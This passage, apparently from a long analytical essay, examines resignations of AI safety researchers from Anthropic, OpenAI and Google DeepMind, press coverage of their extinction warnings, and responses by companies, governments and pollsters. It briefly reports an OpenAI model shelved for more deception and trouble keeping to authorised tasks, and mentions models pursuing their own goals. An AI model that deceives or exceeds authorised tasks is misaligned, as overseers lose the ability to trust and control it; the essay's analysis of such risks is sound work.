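Bengio's view of the industry helps to explain this. In remarks at a summit in Copenhagen, recorded in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he argued that companies race even when people of goodwill lead them, because a company that does not match its rivals will disappear. He saw democratic rules that apply to every company as the only way out. If he is right, a safety researcher who wins over the chief executive still has not changed the pace, because the company would not survive slowing down alone.

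However, the same reasoning weakens the case for leaving. If competition sets the pace, a company that loses some of its safety staff will continue at the same speed, possibly with weaker safeguards. Departures would then reduce the risk only if they persuaded voters and governments to impose the rules that Bengio wants.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best evidence that this can happen. Interconnects wrote that it spread the discussion of extinction further than even experienced AI commentators would have predicted. But the newsletter attributed much of this to timing. Public worry was already rising, and Coxon's resignation happened to set it off, though it looked like just another researcher quitting over safety. The next hundred resignations might achieve less than Coxon's did, since each is less newsworthy than the last.

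David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its products, left the company a few days before the appeal. Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, reports that he left because he thought the company's "culture is broken". His departure gave the public a criticism from someone who knew how the reports were made, but his replacement may be less willing to include bad news in them.

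### Whether someone else would do the work

The reason O'Callahan heard most from his colleagues was that someone else would build AGI anyway. This is partly a claim about how easily a company can replace an employee. In a made-up example, a team of 50 engineers needs three years to design a chip. One of them leaves at the start, the post stays empty for four months, and the replacement then does 90% as much work. The team loses 4 + 0.1 × 32 = 7.2 months of work out of 1,800, or 0.4%, which delays the chip by about four days. If the company never filled the post, the team would lose 36 months of work, or 2%, and finish about three weeks late.

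The colleagues were right that one ordinary resignation hardly slows a project. The effect is larger when the person is hard to replace or when many leave together, but Turner explained that a joint walkout is difficult to arrange because a company can offer the group's most senior members large bonuses to stay. If a few accept, the rest lose confidence that leaving would matter.

Someone who argues that a departing engineer's replacement would do the same harm should also accept that a departing safety researcher's replacement would do much of the same good. The second claim may be less true than the first, because there are far fewer experienced alignment researchers than good engineers. Also, if everyone who worries about AI leaves, the company will replace them with people who worry less, and fewer employees will object when it takes a risk.

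O'Callahan gave a different answer, which does not depend on how much difference he made. He wrote in 2025 that people should weigh their influence for good against their "personal culpability for accelerating AI progress", and that God would certainly do so. For believers, this made the argument that someone else would do the work anyway "rather less forceful". The point does not require religion, since most people think it wrong to help with a burglary even if the burglars could easily have found another driver. But the comparison works only for someone who already thinks the work is wrong. An engineer who expects cheaper AI to do more good than harm has no reason to feel culpable.

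### Access to the models

Safety researchers have a reason to stay that O'Callahan lacked, because their work may require models that only the companies have. METR's investigators, for example, could not run the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The companies also argue that safety depends on building stronger models. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI hope more powerful AI will work out how to make future AI safe. If they are right, the most important safety research of the next few years will take place inside a handful of companies, and researchers who leave will not take part in it.

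The argument is convenient for companies that want to build stronger models anyway, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public when the executives made it. It could still be correct, though Fortune noted that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time but can do more damage when they don't.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, has strong reasons to stay. If he left, he would lose access to unreleased models and authority over a large research programme. An engineer who makes the same models cheaper to run would not give up comparable work by leaving. One can therefore think both that O'Callahan was right to leave and that Hubinger is right to stay.

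Bengio's appeal is aimed at people like Hubinger, which makes it harder to defend than a call for chip designers to quit. The best argument for it is that safety work also helps a company compete. Customers want models that follow instructions and refuse to help criminals, and a respected safety team makes it easier to reassure regulators and recruit idealistic staff. A researcher may therefore do useful alignment work and speed up the race at the same time. Which effect is larger depends on the research, since making a chatbot more reliable has much more commercial value than a test that could stop the release of a profitable model.

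People who leave also need somewhere else to work. Bengio leads LawZero, a nonprofit trying to develop an AI built around honest prediction. Critics doubt that such a project can keep up, because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. Research on how to monitor or evaluate models costs less than building a rival to them, so it is easier to move outside the companies, if they grant access. Turner had no new job when he published his essay. He had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and few people can afford to do the same.

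### Speaking as an employee

Leaving gives people more freedom to speak, but less than one might expect. Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction while employed by Anthropic. O'Callahan was working for Google DeepMind when he published his view that AI would probably be disastrous, and he stayed there for another ten months.

But both men were writing about AI in general, and criticism of a particular decision is harder to publish from inside. Turner avoided the press throughout his campaign, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from within and to be fair to people like Dean. He published a detailed account naming the executives involved only after he resigned, and he still kept most of what Dean told him over lunch private.

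Many employees may also say less than their employers would allow. Nobody O'Callahan met on his trip brought up the dangers of AI before he did, but most were then ready to talk about them, and some seemed relieved. He thought everyone would be better off knowing which colleagues were enthusiastic about AI and which were only trying to limit the damage. Such conversations could make staying more useful, because employees who know others share their doubts can act together.

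### Deciding in advance

Those who stay risk never feeling that the time to leave has come, because each new model is only slightly more capable than the last and there is always a reason to wait for a better moment to object. Turner made a related criticism of Google's revised AI principles, under which the company weighs benefits against harms case by case. He wrote that a principle is something you commit to beforehand so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later.

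An employee could apply this to resignation by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the release of a model that had failed a safety test or an order to keep a serious incident secret. Some of O'Callahan's colleagues already had such a limit. When he asked whether Google would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat, a few told him they would quit if it did. He found it interesting that this was a firmer limit for them than the threats to human existence.

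## News coverage and the response of companies and politicians

Chughtai and Engels published their warnings on X, but most people who heard about them probably did so through a news agency or another outlet's rewrite. The two posts got attention largely because of Coxon. His own post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). The country singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

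### How the reports spread

The press was slow to pick up Engels's post, and technology and business outlets covered it first. IT之家's report, which 凤凰网 republished, appeared about 15 hours after he posted. Seven hours later, Fraga (2026), in *Pesquisador da DeepMind deixa equipe de segurança*, correctly told Brazilian readers that a DeepMind researcher had left the safety team and was warning about the next five years. On Monday 14 September, Yicai covered Engels, Benton and Coxon together in an article about companies that warn of losing control of AI but keep training it.

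Chughtai's post spread faster because it was covered by news agencies, whose articles other outlets buy and often print unchanged. About nine hours after he posted, the Singapore broadcaster CNA was carrying a Reuters story. By the end of Tuesday, the Express Tribune in Pakistan, Daily Maverick in South Africa and a classic-hits radio station in Peoria, Illinois, had published the same story. AFP wrote its own account, which ran in the Jamaica Observer on Tuesday and in Uganda's New Vision on Wednesday.

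The number of countries where the warning appeared exaggerates the amount of reporting, because outlets in Singapore, South Africa and Illinois ran the same article. That article added little to the post. Reuters looked up Chughtai's job on LinkedIn and asked Google for comment, but neither agency's story contains an interview with him.

Several Indian outlets did not cover Engels until Tuesday, two days after the first reports. Mathrubhumi, which publishes in Malayalam, presented his departure as the latest in a series of resignations by experts at leading AI companies.

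### What the headlines got wrong

The worst mistake was in the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran, which called Engels Google's chief AI scientist in its headline. Further down, the article correctly describes him as a researcher on the AGI safety team. Hassabis was the chief scientist of Google's parent company. The newspaper also told readers that Engels had revealed major secrets about the dangers of AI, but the incidents he listed match ones that were already public.

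Charles (2026), in *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job*, also overstated Chughtai's seniority, though to a lesser degree. Reuters described him as a research engineer, the title on his LinkedIn profile. Titles matter because readers judge a warning partly by how much the person giving it could know. A research engineer may know a great deal about one project but little about the company's plans or its strongest unreleased models, which a chief scientist would know.

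Fraga (2026), in *Dois pesquisadores do Google DeepMind pedem demissão*, attributed Chughtai's phrase "kill us all" to Engels as well, as Kanchwala's headline did, although Fraga had described Engels's warning correctly two days before. In October, the headline of Milmo's article about the resignation of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also mentioned another expert's "50% chance we all die". A hurried reader could easily make a similar mistake and take this for Robinson's own estimate.

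In Russia, Life.ru's *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026) gave fear for humanity as Chughtai's reason for leaving. That may be true, but neither the article nor Reuters or AFP quotes him saying so. Unlike the agencies, the article also reported, in paraphrase, that Chughtai thought systems intellectually superior to people in many fields could appear within the next few years. This supports the view that he considers superintelligence close, though a system could be superior in many fields without being superintelligent.

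In Pakistan, The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) counted Chughtai among a "growing chorus of whistleblowers". A whistleblower exposes wrongdoing that an organisation has hidden from the public, but Chughtai gave his opinion about publicly available facts, and the press quoted no accusation against Google.

Reuters made a subtler mistake. Its headline and first sentence put "kill all humans" in quotation marks as Chughtai's warning, but the words it goes on to quote from him are "kill us all". According to Forlini, the other phrase comes from Hubinger's reply to Coxon. The meaning hardly changes, but the three men's wording shows how the warnings are related:

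- Coxon wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out.
- Hubinger answered that "we really do earnestly believe" it.
- Chughtai wrote "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all".

Chughtai almost certainly had Coxon's post in mind, which is better evidence that Coxon influenced him than the dates alone. Coxon described what other people believed and included a deadline, while Chughtai gave his own view and no deadline. Fortune's headline on Forlini's article and Punjabi Jagran's summary both presented Coxon's description of his colleagues' beliefs as his own claim.

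Accounts of Engels's post also differ on whether he called the problem the most important in the world or one of the most important. Yicai and Punjabi Jagran both report the more modest claim.

Probably the biggest distortion was that the headlines left out Chughtai's proposal. He thought that people could still navigate AI safely if companies coordinated, and Reuters included this in its article. The News International mentioned a slowdown near the top of its article but described it as global, whereas the parts of his post that Reuters quoted were about the race between AI companies.

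### Google's response

Google did not respond when Reuters asked about Chughtai's post, but Reuters noted that it had asked outside business hours. Its story came out at about 10.20 on Monday night in California, where Google has its headquarters.

Hassabis came closest of any senior figure to replying. AFP listed him among the supporters of a slower pace of development, but he was supporting a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive rather than answering his former staff. AFP called him Google DeepMind's president, though he had become its chair in August.

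Google decided to reorganise its work on AI risk before either man posted, so the decision was not a response to their posts. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on 28 August that the company was moving a team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles its lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The article describes it as an AI responsibility team, which may not be the AGI safety team.

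In November Google commented on whether its researchers may speak freely. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, describes a staff petition to remove a clause in DeepMind contracts that forbids employees to criticise the company even after they leave. Google told the Post that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It had started to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee, speaking anonymously, said that nobody could enforce the clause, so it must exist to "intimidate people".

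Such a clause could help to explain why Chughtai and Engels criticised the whole industry instead of Google, but there are simpler explanations. Engels wrote that he had liked his job, and both men thought the problem was the race, which no single company controls. Turner named Google executives in his essay after he left, despite the clause. The clause is more relevant to people who have said nothing, because it makes their silence weaker evidence that they have no complaints.

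### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September, the same day as Engels's post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must control the pace of frontier development to give safety work time to catch up. According to 凤凰网, he proposed that independent evaluators get access to frontier systems, that leading companies coordinate with governments, and that this eventually grow into wider international cooperation.

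Letting evaluators in is the easiest of these steps, because a company can do it without anyone else's agreement, and Anthropic promised to do so. Coordination is harder because rivals and a government have to agree. International cooperation is harder still because it would have to include countries that see one another as competitors in AI.

Yicai reports that Amodei expected groups of AI agents to be able to take over much of the complex work on the internet within 6 to 12 months, and wanted stricter safeguards before then. In an interview the next day, he said that people had already tried to use AI to develop biological weapons and make viruses more infectious. He was therefore worried about misuse as well as the misalignment that concerned Chughtai and Engels. A slower pace would help with both, but they require different work, because better safeguards against dangerous requests would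 do little about a model that pursues its own goals.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrated the mismatch in speed between AI and political institutions by comparing them to the hobbits and Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Making politics faster or AI slower could close that gap, and in September he asked for AI to slow down.

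Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei. Reuters called their backing rare. Neither Reuters nor Yicai reported that either man promised anything specific.

Yicai compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for the first company.

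| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, although both would score 3 if they both slowed down. An executive in this position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing.

The choice changes if winning the race is dangerous. Suppose racing while a rival slows down is worth only 2.5, because the winner might lose control of what it builds. If the rival slows down with probability p, then slowing down is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p. Slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds.

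The two versions call for different remedies. In the first, a company gains by racing even if its rival is certain to slow down, so trust would not help and governments would have to make racing less advantageous. In the second, companies mainly need to trust one another, and outside evaluators could help by confirming that a rival has slowed down. Amodei's proposals cover both versions, so executives' agreement with him does not settle which one applies. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with either.

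### Trump and Huang

President Donald Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September he called Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Trump immediately accused people who worry about AI of promoting a "hoax", according to *Trump Calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Live Onstage* (James, 2026).

AFP reports that Trump called the warnings about AI's risks a hoax, while Reuters reports that he used the word on social media for the industry's call for regulation. The charge against the industry is easier to defend, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and one can suspect them of this without thinking that AI is safe. Calling the warnings a hoax would mean that people like Chughtai and Engels are deliberately deceiving the public, and nothing reported about either man suggests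 that.

Huang called it "irresponsible" to make such predictions and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". He is right that nobody has a scientific way to calculate the chance of extinction, but Chughtai gave no such figure, and he pointed to a break-in that outside investigators have documented in detail. Nobody can test forecasts about superintelligence before it exists, including forecasts that it will be safe. Huang has a commercial interest, because AI companies buy Nvidia's chips and would probably need fewer if they slowed down.

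Yicai makes a better case against slowing down, one that doesn't assume anyone is dishonest. It argues that a slowdown would delay the benefits of more capable AI, including better safety tools, and might let developers who face fewer restrictions take the lead.

Trump and Huang were taking part in an argument that Coxon had started and Amodei had widened over the weekend. Their remarks were almost certainly not replies to Chughtai, although they can look that way in AFP's article, which moves from his post to their comments. James's report of the phone call came out just over an hour after Chughtai posted and about eight hours before Reuters covered him. No politician or executive responds to Chughtai by name in the AFP and Reuters articles.

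### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about doom to advertise how powerful their products are. Yicai reports that people in the industry also ask why a company that believed its own warnings would spend so much building stronger models.

Coxon, who had worked at two of these companies, denied that the danger was a marketing gimmick. According to Yicai, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the risk. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well, but expected others to behave less responsibly and concluded that they had to develop the technology first. He called this an arrogant gamble. His account explains how people can fear the technology and still build it, if they expect a worse company to win otherwise. That belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, and it does not prove that the fear is justified.

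During O'Callahan's visits to Google DeepMind's offices in 2025, colleagues who had kept quiet about their doubts shared them when he asked, though they had nothing to sell him. This suggests that the warnings were not only marketing, since in that case one would expect employees to sound alarmed in public and relaxed in private.

The charge is also a rather poor fit for people who have left their companies. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company went public, and Engels turned down offers from two companies whose employees hoped to become rich. The reports don't include what Chughtai gave up by leaving, so there is less evidence in his case.

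Researchers who leave an AI company can still have incentives to emphasize the risks. METR relies mainly on donations, and BlueDot Impact needs people who want to study AI risk, so both benefit when the public worries more. People who have given up a good job may also want to believe that leaving was necessary. These incentives seem weaker than the money Engels turned down, and he must already have been worried to choose METR.

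A more serious problem is selection bias, since researchers who are not worried rarely resign and announce it on X. Yicai's article ends by saying that the people closest to the most advanced models have become more worried as the technology matures, and it treats this as a signal to take seriously. But ten alarmed resignations would produce the same headlines at a company of 100 researchers as at one of 5,000. Only a survey of the staff, including those who stay, could show how common the worry is.

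Critics of Coxon complained instead that he offered no evidence. Forlini called his post vague and wanted documents, examples of bad decisions, or proposals for new laws. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that he had revealed nothing new about the companies' practices. All three wrote about Coxon before Chughtai and Engels posted.

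The complaint applies less strongly to Chughtai and Engels. Chughtai named a specific incident, Engels listed four kinds of misbehaviour and the questions he planned to study, and both asked for a controlled pace. But in the parts of their posts that the press reported, neither identified a project that should stop or a law that should pass. Forlini also saw an advantage in Coxon's vagueness, which she thought might encourage other researchers to speak because they would not feel they had to prove everything. Engels and Chughtai both spoke within four days of her article.

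### What companies and governments did by December

On 28 September, two weeks after Chughtai's post, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI paused voluntarily because of its own tests, and the pause was short. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

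On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts would meet part of Chughtai's request for transparency. Google did not sign, even though the agreement does not control the pace of development and Hassabis had backed a slowdown two months earlier. Meta, the United States and China did not sign either.

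Three days later, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His request comes closest to the coordination Chughtai and Engels wanted, but the UN cannot force the countries that matter most to join.

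### What the polls show

Most Americans agree with the two men that AI is moving too fast. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64% of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was moving too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in all of them. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

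Someone who told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned" may think extinction very unlikely, as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Being concerned also does not imply support for a particular policy, such as a pause that would delay new medicines.

The polls can't show whether Chughtai and Engels changed anyone's mind. Pollsters would need to have asked similar people the same question just before and just after the posts. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the posts from that of Coxon's post, Amodei's essay and Trump's phone call, which all came within a week of one another. Forlini wrote on 10 September that anxiety about AI had already reached an all-time high, and gave the Hugging Face break-in, data centres and fears about jobs as possible reasons.

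### How much the two posts changed

The idea of a deliberate slowdown was spreading through the industry before either man posted. Sloan (2026) noted this in *Pacing consensus* on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. He quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become common until companies had shared safety standards. Staff at the leading AI companies had already asked the US government in July to support a slower pace.

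The later events had their own causes and could easily have happened without Chughtai's and Engels's posts. OpenAI shelved a model that did badly in its tests, and the nonprofits based their lawsuit partly on what company leaders had said. Amodei published his essay on the day Engels posted and two days before Chughtai did, so neither post is likely to have prompted it.

Their posts made it less plausible that Coxon's warning was a product of the culture at Anthropic, where people have long talked about catastrophe, or of his disappointment with the two companies he had worked for. Chughtai and Engels had worked at a third company, on a team that studied the danger, and Engels said he had been happy there.
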